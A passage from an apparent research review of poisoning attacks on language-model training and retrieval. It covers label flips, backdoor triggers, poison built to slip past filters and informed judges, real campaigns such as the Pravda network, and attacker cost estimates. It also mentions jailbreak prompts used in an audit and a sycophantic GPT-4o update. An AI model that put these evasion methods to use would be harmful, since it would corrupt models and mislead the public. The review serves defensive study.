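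In return, the attacker's poison doesn't contain the target text, so searching the dataset for the secret response won't find it. Preventing the model from repeating its training data word for word won't block the response either. However, inserting the secret prompt and response directly into the data took less work and was more effective in the same experiments.

Calculating the poison doesn't make it hard to notice either. The calculated texts were strings of disconnected words, and a standard quality filter marked all of them as low quality. The texts praising one company over another took no calculation and were in ordinary English.

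## Experiments on detecting poisoned data

In most of these experiments, researchers trained the model on everything the attacker supplied, whereas a real developer filters the data first. Skill and inside knowledge often added little to an attack's strength, but they could still matter a lot if they helped the poisoned data get past the filters.

### What the filters look for

A developer rarely knows what an attack will look like, so most filters search for examples that are statistically unusual. The simplest measure is the loss. If a reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other, the pair's loss is about 0.05, but it would be about 3.05 if an attacker had flipped the label. A high-loss filter trains a model once, discards the pairs with the largest losses and trains again. This assumes that the first model hasn't learned what the attacker wanted to teach it. If the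 poisoned pairs contain a clear trigger, the model may learn them so well that their losses are unusually small, in which case the developer needs a low-loss filter instead.

A spectral filter uses the features that a network computes for each example. Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of example $i$, $\bar h$ the average, and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most. The filter discards the examples with the highest

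$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)^\top v\big)^2$$

This works if the poisoned examples form a group so far from the rest that the gap determines $v$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned and the centres of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the clean data has a variance of 1 there, the groups must be about 4.6 apart to double it when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 18 apart when 0.3% is. Small attacks are much harder to find this way. Clustering methods use a similar idea, grouping examples by their features or gradients and discarding small groups that lie apart from the others.

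ALIBI, a label privacy method, keeps all the data but adds random noise to the labels, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each label probably was. Because of the noise, changing one label multiplies the probability of any training result by at most $e^{p}$, where $p$ is a privacy setting, and changing $k$ labels multiplies it by at most $e^{kp}$. With $p=0.1$, the limit is about 1.1 for one label but about 8,100 for 90 coordinated labels. The guarantee therefore offers almost no protection against a group of flips, although the noise may still help in practice.

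### Filters on preference data

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs to plant a backdoor, which makes a model harmful when a trigger appears, and then tried several filters. The spectral filter didn't separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Clustering by gradient produced a few groups that were mostly poison, but each contained only one to five pairs. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen the pairs at random, by gradient or by DPO score.

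Discarding low-loss pairs removed about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by DPO score, the attacker's most effective way of choosing them, but did poorly against those chosen at random or by gradient. A likely reason is that choosing by DPO score had picked pairs whose two answers the model could easily tell apart. Once the model had learned the trigger, it could fit the reversed labels on those pairs just as easily, which gave them a low loss.

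Even so, the attacker might do better to keep choosing pairs by score. On the reward-model scale, one selected pair had about the same effect as four random ones. If the filter removed 60% of the selected pairs, the rest would still have as much effect as 1.6 random pairs for each pair the attacker placed. This estimate is rough because the surviving pairs may be the weaker ones, and because Pathmanathan and colleagues report how much poison the filter caught but not how a model trained on the remaining data behaved.

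Wu and colleagues tested defences against label flips without a trigger. On the language-model safety data, the spectral filter, the high-loss filter and ALIBI all made little difference to the attack, which had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. The high-loss filter failed even though it was given the number of flipped labels, which no real developer would know, and discarded 1.5 times that many pairs. They left out a fourth defence, Meta-Sift, because it requires too much repeated training for a model of this size.

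ALIBI did better elsewhere. On product ratings with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped in two of the three robot tasks. In the Atari games it was the most consistent defence, though the high-loss filter usually came close. The product-rating test used a gradient attack on a linear reward model, while the robot and Atari tests used a simple distance rule on neural networks. Because the data and models also differed, these results don't show that gradient attacks are easier to defend against.

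Developers can't rely on accuracy checks to detect poisoning either. In most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned reward models ranked ordinary test pairs nearly as well as clean models did.

### More annotators for each pair

Wu and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority vote, though they didn't test this. They also recommend dividing the labelling among many people. The safety dataset they used comes from a collection of about 330,000 pairs labelled by only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it.

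Majority votes could limit how many labels a few attackers control. Suppose that three of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, label each pair, and that honest annotators always agree. Four attackers would then control the outcome on 0.7% of the pairs, or on 0.07% if five annotators label each pair. The 0.7% is still more than the 0.3% that was enough in the language-model experiment, but the attacker in that experiment could pick the most useful pairs from the whole dataset.

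But honest annotators often disagree. If they are evenly split between two answers, an attacker on a panel with two of them raises the chance that the attacker's preferred answer wins from 50% to 75%. Majority votes therefore protect least on questions of taste or politics, where a biased vote is also hardest to recognise. They don't help with thumbs-up clicks in private chats, because usually only one person sees each answer.

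### Correct labels on altered images

An attacker who knows the model's weights can poison the data without false labels. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to call red traffic lights green. The attacker submitted pictures of green lights, with "green" correctly preferred to "red", and changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The attacker calculated these changes so that training on the pictures would shift the weights in the same direction as training the model to call a red light green.

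This calculation requires the weights the developer starts training from, which are public for an open model. The table compares the attack with ordinary label flips on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. The poisoned share of the data was 2% for the politician and traffic-light tasks and 5% for the car task. The last column shows the results when Jian and Yang trained three other models on the same altered pictures.

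| What the model gets wrong | Label flips | Altered images | Altered images, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's identity | 83.8% | 79.8% | 12.5–20.5% |
| The colour of a car | 64.0% | 66.5% | 15.0–18.5% |
| The colour of a traffic light | 98.5% | 98.0% | 41.0–59.0% |

The attack that used the model's weights was no stronger than flipping labels, which requires no calculation, but it was harder to detect. A reviewer who checks the labels would find them correct, and a majority vote would confirm them. However, the altered pictures lost much of their effect on other models, so this attacker, unlike one who flips labels, depends heavily on having the right weights.

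Jian and Yang also tried three filters that flag outlying images. When the filters discarded 10% of the data, the best caught 13% of the poison and the other two caught less than 1%. Discarding images at random would have caught 10%. The two that did worse than chance were probably flagging isolated images, while the poison consisted of many similar pictures of cars or traffic lights. A filter that flagged unusually dense groups might do better.

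Ordinary image processing was sometimes a better defence. Compressing the altered pictures as JPEG files kept the attack on car colours weak even at larger budgets and meant that the attack on traffic lights needed more poison, but the attack on the politician's identity still worked. An attacker who knew that the developer compresses images could presumably allow for it in the calculation, so it would help to know the pipeline as well as the weights. People might also notice the changes, because Jian and Yang used a language model instead of human reviewers to check that the pictures had kept their meaning.

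### Poison that passes an informed filter

In earlier experiments on subliminal learning, a model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers, but generally only to a model with the same base. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed most of that restriction in *Phantom Transfer*. Their attacker tells one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. The attacker then discards every answer that matches any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which GPT-5.1-mini detects any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

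Draganov and colleagues used Gemma 3, an open Google model, to write the answers and trained GPT-4.1 on them. They then asked GPT-4.1 for its favourite country, religion, leader and so on, in 50 wordings. After training on clean data, it almost never named the target. The table shows how often it did so after training on poisoned data. The judge in the second and fourth columns was GPT-5.1-mini with a full description of the attack, including the target and examples. For comparison, the third column shows the result of removing 10% of the data at random.

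| Target | Poison the judge flagged | After random removal | After the judge's filter | After paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge was effective against some other attacks. When Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-mini descriptions of two of them, it caught every poisoned example in both. It also caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger, even without a description. A different judge, GPT-5, caught every example in two attacks that hid coded messages in harmless multiple-choice answers.

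Draganov and colleagues even trained a classifier on real examples of the poison. It chose among five categories and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but not the other three. Paraphrasing weakened most of the attacks but didn't reliably stop them, so the signal can't lie only in the exact words. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, linking subtle habits of wording and framing to the target.

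Spectral and clustering filters also failed, but this is weak evidence against them because the whole dataset was poisoned in these tests. Both filters look for a minority of odd examples, which can't work without a clean majority to compare them with. In the formula for the spectral filter, $\varepsilon$ is 1 when all the data is poisoned, so the extra variance, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$, is zero.

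The attacker must also control a large share of the dataset. In a test with the Catholicism data, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. The share of poisoned examples mattered here, whereas about 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoors in pretraining at every size tested. A version of the attack with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000. Someone who sells or publishes a whole synthetic dataset could supply that many, but someone who contributes a few hundred examples could not.

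The attacker can't easily predict the result. After training on the same kind of pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 12B 6% of the time. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

### Checking the finished model

A developer who can't find the poisoned data may still detect the bias by questioning the model. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with the untriggered bias, a judge concluded that something was wrong in every case, compared with 30% of cases for a clean model. That false alarm rate is high, but the result would still give a developer a reason to investigate. Direct questioning worked much less well on models whose bias had a trigger. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, barely distinguished either kind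 of poisoned model from a clean one.

Das and colleagues tested two ways to repair a model whose builder had planted a bias about a topic. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the first and replaces words that the suspect model finds far more likely than the trusted one does. Both reduced the bias. On attacks triggered by particular tokens, CleanGen brought the models closer to their original behaviour, but some negative bias from EmbedX, the attack that uses the weights, remained after CROW. White-box knowledge may help a bias survive repair, but the evidence is thin because EmbedX had produced only a small bias to begin with.

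The largest programme on this problem also concentrated on finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors, and later extended it to removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions.

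Neither method solves the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found that models sometimes develop similar weaknesses by accident, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a flaw. Defenders can reduce a backdoor's effect but can't be certain they have removed it. Finding poisoned data was outside the programme's original scope, so these conclusions aren't evidence of how well data filters work. Trigger inversion also doesn't help when a bias appears on ordinary inputs, because there is no trigger to find.

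### Knowing the filter or knowing the weights

An attacker with limited time might learn more from studying the developer's filters than from studying the model. For example, paraphrasing instruction data removes rare-token triggers but not topics, so an attacker who knew that the developer paraphrases would use a topic as the trigger. That choice could decide whether the attack works at all, whereas knowing the weights typically saved only part of the budget. A standard quality filter would have caught the texts that Bouaziz and colleagues computed from a surrogate model.

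*Phantom Transfer* gives only limited support because the attacker screened the poison with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that served as the informed judge. In effect, the attacker had already tested the poison against the filter. The judge may have missed the poison because of this screening, or the signal may be too faint for any judge to detect. Distinguishing these explanations would require screening the poison with one model and filtering it with an unrelated one.

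Other results count against the hypothesis. Jian and Yang's attacker used the weights to hide the poison, and didn't need to test it against any filter. Wu and colleagues flipped labels in language data, and the flips got past all the defences they tried, although the attacker had not designed the flips to do so. If a filter barely works, an attacker gains little by knowing about it. Filters may often barely work on preference labels, because a false label can look just like an honest difference of opinion.

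The hypothesis is plausible where a filter is strong and predictable, but nobody appears to have tested it directly. A fair test would give four attackers the same budget and goal. One would know only the weights, one only the filter, one both, and one neither. Researchers would then compare the models trained on the filtered data.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that published experiments can't show how much of a real attack large developers' private filters would remove. Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so whatever checks the service applied didn't stop the poisoned data. But screening customers' uploads is a different job from filtering OpenAI's own training data, and short answers that slightly favor Britain break no obvious rule. An outside attacker would also find it hard to learn how much the private filters remove, because if the finished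 model shows no bias, the filters may have removed the poisoned data or the data may not have worked.

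## Observed attempts to bias deployed systems

People with no access to any model have tried to bias commercial AI systems, and some of them changed what chatbots told the public. A changed answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned a planted claim in training or the system retrieved it through a search, but timing can help. Developers usually collect training data months before they release a model, so a claim that appears in a chatbot's answers within a day or two of publication almost certainly came from a search.

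In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with Twitter users. People with nothing more than Twitter accounts soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. But some of Tay's worst posts only repeated text that users had asked it to repeat, so those posts aren't evidence that it had learned anything.

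### Web pages that chatbots found by searching

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots that repeated it had found the page by searching. A day is far too short to pretrain a model on a new page and release it, although the security expert Bruce Schneier presents the incident as an attack on training data in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

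This was easy because nobody else had ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and the chatbots found nothing to contradict the page. Researchers call a topic with so little reliable coverage a data void. Companies can exploit data voids too. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes how AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online, and how AI financial advice came from sponsored content.

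An attacker may not need a website. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports on research in which short passages, even in a single user comment, led AI agents to produce spam or scam content fairly consistently.

The false report of Donald Trump's death also began with user posts. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai invent stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One post claimed that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, and gave Vance's age as 205. A site called WKNA49 then ran the story as news. By 25 June, AI summaries of search results in DuckDuckGo's Search Assist stated that Trump was dead.

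The answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and fixed the result. The company uses models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026). It therefore presumably changed what the model read or how the summary worked, rather than the model's weights.

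All of this suggests that the rabies answer came from retrieved text. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless calls the case data poisoning. The group's posts may also have entered some developer's training data, but the rabies answer is not evidence that they did.

Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group's methods resemble what marketers call AI engine optimisation, in which brands try to influence AI answers about themselves.

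### Faulty code for crawlers

The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, targets training data directly. Participating website owners hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. One of them told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. But website owners need no AI expertise to take part, because the project supplies the faulty code.

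Nobody appears to have shown that this code reached a training set or harmed a model. Landymore leaves open how many websites will take part and how easily AI companies can filter out the code. General sabotage should require a great deal of text, since Halder and colleagues found that damage to a model's overall ability depends on the share of corrupted data. Developers can also find many errors in code by running it. If the project succeeded, it would make models worse at programming but would not necessarily make them favour any company or politician.

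### The Pravda network

The most closely studied attempt is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites separate from the long-established Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and contain almost no original writing. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

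Hardly anyone reads the websites of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. One English-language site averaged 955 unique visitors a month, according to an investigation by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2025). The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network was probably writing for AI systems, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". But an ineffective campaign would also have few readers, and the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

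More direct evidence shows that Russian propagandists want to influence AI. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Bloomberg later obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's investigation, describes plans to influence search engines and chatbots through sites resembling Wikipedia. The agency built at least three of these sites, which their hosting company later blocked, and another project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The documents establish a motive, but they concern a different organisation and don't show that any chatbot changed.

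### Why two audits disagreed

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based news network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). In a similar academic test a month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found far less repetition and concluded that their results gave little support to the idea of LLM grooming (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

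| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits differ mostly in how often chatbots repeated the network's false claims. Those rates differed almost sevenfold, while the rates of links to the network's sites were fairly similar.

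The wording of the questions probably explains much of it. NewsGuard presented each claim three times, as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Its overall figure combines all three, so users who simply asked whether a claim was true may have received false answers much less often.

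Ukraine never banned Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, but when NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned it, six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. The academic audit asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to the Pravda network (*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025). In an informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the claim.

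The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for not separating claims that a chatbot repeated from claims that it flagged as disinformation. But NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunking if it identifies the claim as misinformation. If NewsGuard followed those rules, the second criticism can apply only to answers with weaker warnings.

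The choice of chatbots could account for some of the gap, since NewsGuard tested six that the academics didn't. If the four chatbots in both tests repeated false claims in only 5% of their answers to NewsGuard, as they did for the academics, the other six must have done so in about 53% of theirs to produce NewsGuard's total. NewsGuard didn't publish results for each chatbot, so nobody outside the company can check.

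### Gaps in coverage and deliberate manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to data voids. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions. Five questions based on NewsGuard's produced 14 links, and five that closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites produced 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no links in 96 answers. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

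The pattern doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who invents a story that no reliable outlet covers creates a data void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected topics. That is evidence against careful targeting, but indiscriminate publishing can still fill gaps. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that AI systems pick up laundered stories by accident and that people also deliberately try to corrupt these systems.

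Links are also a poor test of what a model learned in training, because a model can repeat a learned claim without citing anything. In the academic audit, Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, whereas nearly all the links to the network came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or made them up, and the audit can't show which explanation is right. The paper also acknowledges that 416 answers to 13 questions are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

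A smaller test again points to retrieval. In late 2025, Andreyeva (*Taming the Machines*) asked four chatbots about the network's story that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Zelensky. Perplexity, an AI search engine, confirmed the story, citing the network's sites among others. A week later, Perplexity called the story unconfirmed and noted that it had appeared mostly on anonymous and propaganda sites. Such a quick change more likely came from new search results than from new weights.

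### Follow-up tests

Later audits found some rates between those of the first two audits and some far above both. Andreyeva reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources in 18% of chatbot answers. The institute's own account, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), also discusses data voids as possible targets for hostile states. In July 2026, the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda group. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the group's narratives without giving their source, and 52% rebutted them.

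The highest rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen to target data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news barely did. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%, but these figures include answers that warned against the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. Because the 70% rate applies only to data voids, it doesn't show an increase since the 2025 audits, which used a wider range of questions.

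Some of the claims were so recent that the models probably didn't learn them in training. One question was about a Russian announcement in July 2026 that a Ukrainian village had been captured, and the models were answering it by August. Across eight answers to the same question, Mistral sometimes found no evidence of the capture, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia with or without a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore weak evidence of how often it does so.

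GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Blocking may have little effect if other sites carry the same stories, which is likely when a network mostly republishes what others have written.

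### Did propaganda reach training data?

Content from the Pravda network has at least reached Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 pieces of its content a year later. That is far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant gibberish backdoors, but those backdoors relied on a rare trigger, which propaganda lacks. The 40,000 pieces are also very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

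DFRLab couldn't check whether any model had learned from the network, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. It did find that, given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model could complete the article almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

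So propaganda did enter the training data of a widely used model. But RT may have written the article only for human readers, and a model that can complete a text doesn't necessarily treat the text's claims as true. The test also used the base model, before alignment training, so it doesn't show what the finished chatbot would tell a user. DFRLab goes too far when it says only full retraining can remove harmful content, since instruction tuning on clean data has sometimes removed most of a planted bias.

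Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies are empty. A propagandist would need to know how the crawler works to avoid that mistake, but wouldn't need to know anything about the model.

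Propaganda can also enter training data through sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the network's sites. A developer that blocked those sites could still train on Wikipedia articles that repeated their claims. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering the network's sites, along with other domains under EU sanctions, out of a model's training data. Its developers knew of no earlier model for which this had been done.

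### No confirmed attack on alignment training

No public source appears to confirm that anyone has used malicious data to alter a production model's alignment training. The cases since Tay involve search results or text that might enter pretraining, not instruction examples or preference labels.

| Case | Did it reach retrieved text? | Did it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | No search involved | Tay learned from users, but its posts don't show how much |
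| Invented hot-dog contest | Yes | Unknown |
| Trump rabies story | Yes | Unknown |
| Poison Fountain | No known case | Not shown |
| Pravda network | Yes | In Common Crawl, but not shown in any model's training |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update comes closest to an attack on alignment data, because users' votes probably influenced a production model, but those users weren't attackers. The other cases show that people have political and commercial motives to influence AI answers, that many need only the ability to publish a page or post, and that the results can reach the public. These cases can't show that a model's weights changed, let alone its values. A chatbot that repeats a planted story may behave as before on every other subject.

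The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their instruction or preference data, and false preference labels are hard to recognise. A developer that discovered such an attack might also not disclose it.

To confirm that an attack on training data biased a deployed model, investigators would have to find the malicious examples, retrain the model without them, and see whether the bias disappeared. For a closed model, only the developer can do this. Outsiders can ask the chatbot the same questions with search turned off, but even if the bias persisted, they wouldn't know who introduced it or whether it was deliberate.

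## Cost estimates and threat assessments: who can reach the data

There is no confirmed attack on a production model's alignment training, so any estimate of the threat has to start from who can reach the data, how much of it they can change, and why they would want to. Seven kinds of attacker are plausible, though the motives and obstacles listed here are partly guesswork.

| Attacker | Access | Likely budget | Skill needed | Plausible motive | Main obstacle |
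|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators and their contractors | Labels on assigned pairs, sometimes the text; a contractor may control whole deliveries | Thousands of labels each | Almost none | A bribe, politics or a grievance | Annotators can't choose which pairs they get |
| Ordinary users | Votes and prompts | A few votes per account | Almost none | Politics or mischief | Everyone else's votes |
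| Website owners and marketers | Their own pages, and comments on other people's | One page to many thousands | Writing, plus some scripting for mass comments | Sales or political influence | Filters, and later training on clean data |
| People who upload datasets | Whole training examples | Up to an entire dataset | Data curation | Sabotage, advertising or theft | Getting a developer to use the data |
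| Operators of training platforms | Their customers' data, code and weights | Everything a customer uploads | Software engineering | Sabotage or state pressure | Large developers can train in-house |
| Staff of AI developers | Data, code and weights | Very large | Considerable, but they already have it | Ideology, money or coercion | Colleagues, logs and access controls |
| States | Any of the above, through payment, pressure or hacking | Very large | They can hire it | Propaganda or espionage | Exposure, and not knowing what worked |

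### Four annotators out of 70

Wu and colleagues drew on a public collection of safety data with about 330,000 pairs, labelled by 70 annotators. If the annotators shared the work equally, each labelled about 4,700 pairs, and four colluding annotators could have altered about 18,900, or 5.7% of the total. The table compares this with the poison shares that worked in experiments, assuming that the same shares would work here and that each malicious annotator flips every label.

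| Goal | Share that worked | Labels out of 330,000 | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote or demote one answer | 0.3% | 990 | 1, using a fifth of their labels |
| Plant a backdoor with randomly chosen pairs | 4–5% | 13,200–16,500 | 3 or 4 |
| Cause broad harm without a trigger, with selected pairs | 25% | 82,500 | 18 |
| Cause broad harm without a trigger, with random pairs | 50% | 165,000 | 35 |

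Four annotators would thus have enough labels for a narrow target and just enough for a backdoor, if they also write the prompts and can add a trigger. They would have far too few labels to make a model harmful in general.

The first row makes the attack look easier than it would be, because an annotator can't pick the most useful pairs from the whole dataset, as Wu and colleagues did. If the 990 most useful pairs were scattered at random, four annotators would see about 57 of them. They could make up the number from the thousands of less useful pairs they have, but nobody has measured how much weaker that attack would be. A manager at the contractor who can edit the finished labels can pick from the whole dataset and needs no accomplices.

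Money is a smaller obstacle. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. At two minutes each, 4,700 comparisons would take about 157 hours, and a worker at that rate would earn roughly $310. A bribe would also have to cover the risk of dismissal, but even at several times the wage, four annotators would cost only a few thousand dollars. The experienced professionals who write some of today's training examples presumably cost far more.

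An annotator who flips every label is easy to catch if others label the same pairs, but one who flips a fifth of them is harder to spot because honest annotators also disagree. Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer could attribute even a drop of more than 10 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy to ordinary disagreement, rather than suspect the preference data.

### One voter among a million

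Suppose a million users each cast ten votes a year on a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains on all ten million votes. One malicious user would supply 0.0001% of them. An attacker would have to add about 111,000 equally active accounts to reach 10%, the share in most of the published voting experiments.

A narrow subject makes this much easier. Suppose one vote in 10,000 concerns a particular small company, which gives 1,000 honest votes, split evenly between flattering and unflattering answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flattering answer has a 50% chance of winning. If one user casts all ten votes on questions about the company, the chance rises to 510/1,010, or 50.5%. If 100 users do so, it rises to 1,500/2,000, or 75%, although they cast only 0.01% of all votes. Even if the honest votes had gone 900 to 100 against the company, those 100 users would raise the flattering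 answer's chance of winning from 10% to 55%.

This calculation treats votes about the company as separate from all others. A real model also learns from votes about similar companies, which could dilute the effect. Developers may also train on only some of the votes. If they use a random 1%, the lone user has about a 10% chance of getting even one vote into the data. The group of 100 can expect to get ten in, alongside ten honest ones. The group would still have half the votes on the subject, but ten votes may be too few to change a large model at all.

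Coordination therefore takes organisation rather than technical skill. It also leaves traces, because a hundred accounts that vote only on one company don't behave like ordinary customers. A developer can also limit how much any account or subject counts. An attacker could make the accounts look more natural by voting honestly on other things, but this would take more time.

Users also write their own prompts, so they can include a trigger. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* describes work by Chen and colleagues (2024) on users who do this, and presents this scenario as more realistic than one in which an attacker can reach the entire preference dataset.

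### What it costs to reach web data

The lowest published prices are for expired web domains and appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It estimates that buying enough control over a dataset to poison it effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a large collection of web images. The agencies conclude that this is a viable threat from attackers with few resources.

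These prices cover control of the domains but not the work of preparing poisoned data, and they don't apply to text that an archive has already copied. The $60 figure is therefore not an estimate of the cost of biasing a chatbot.

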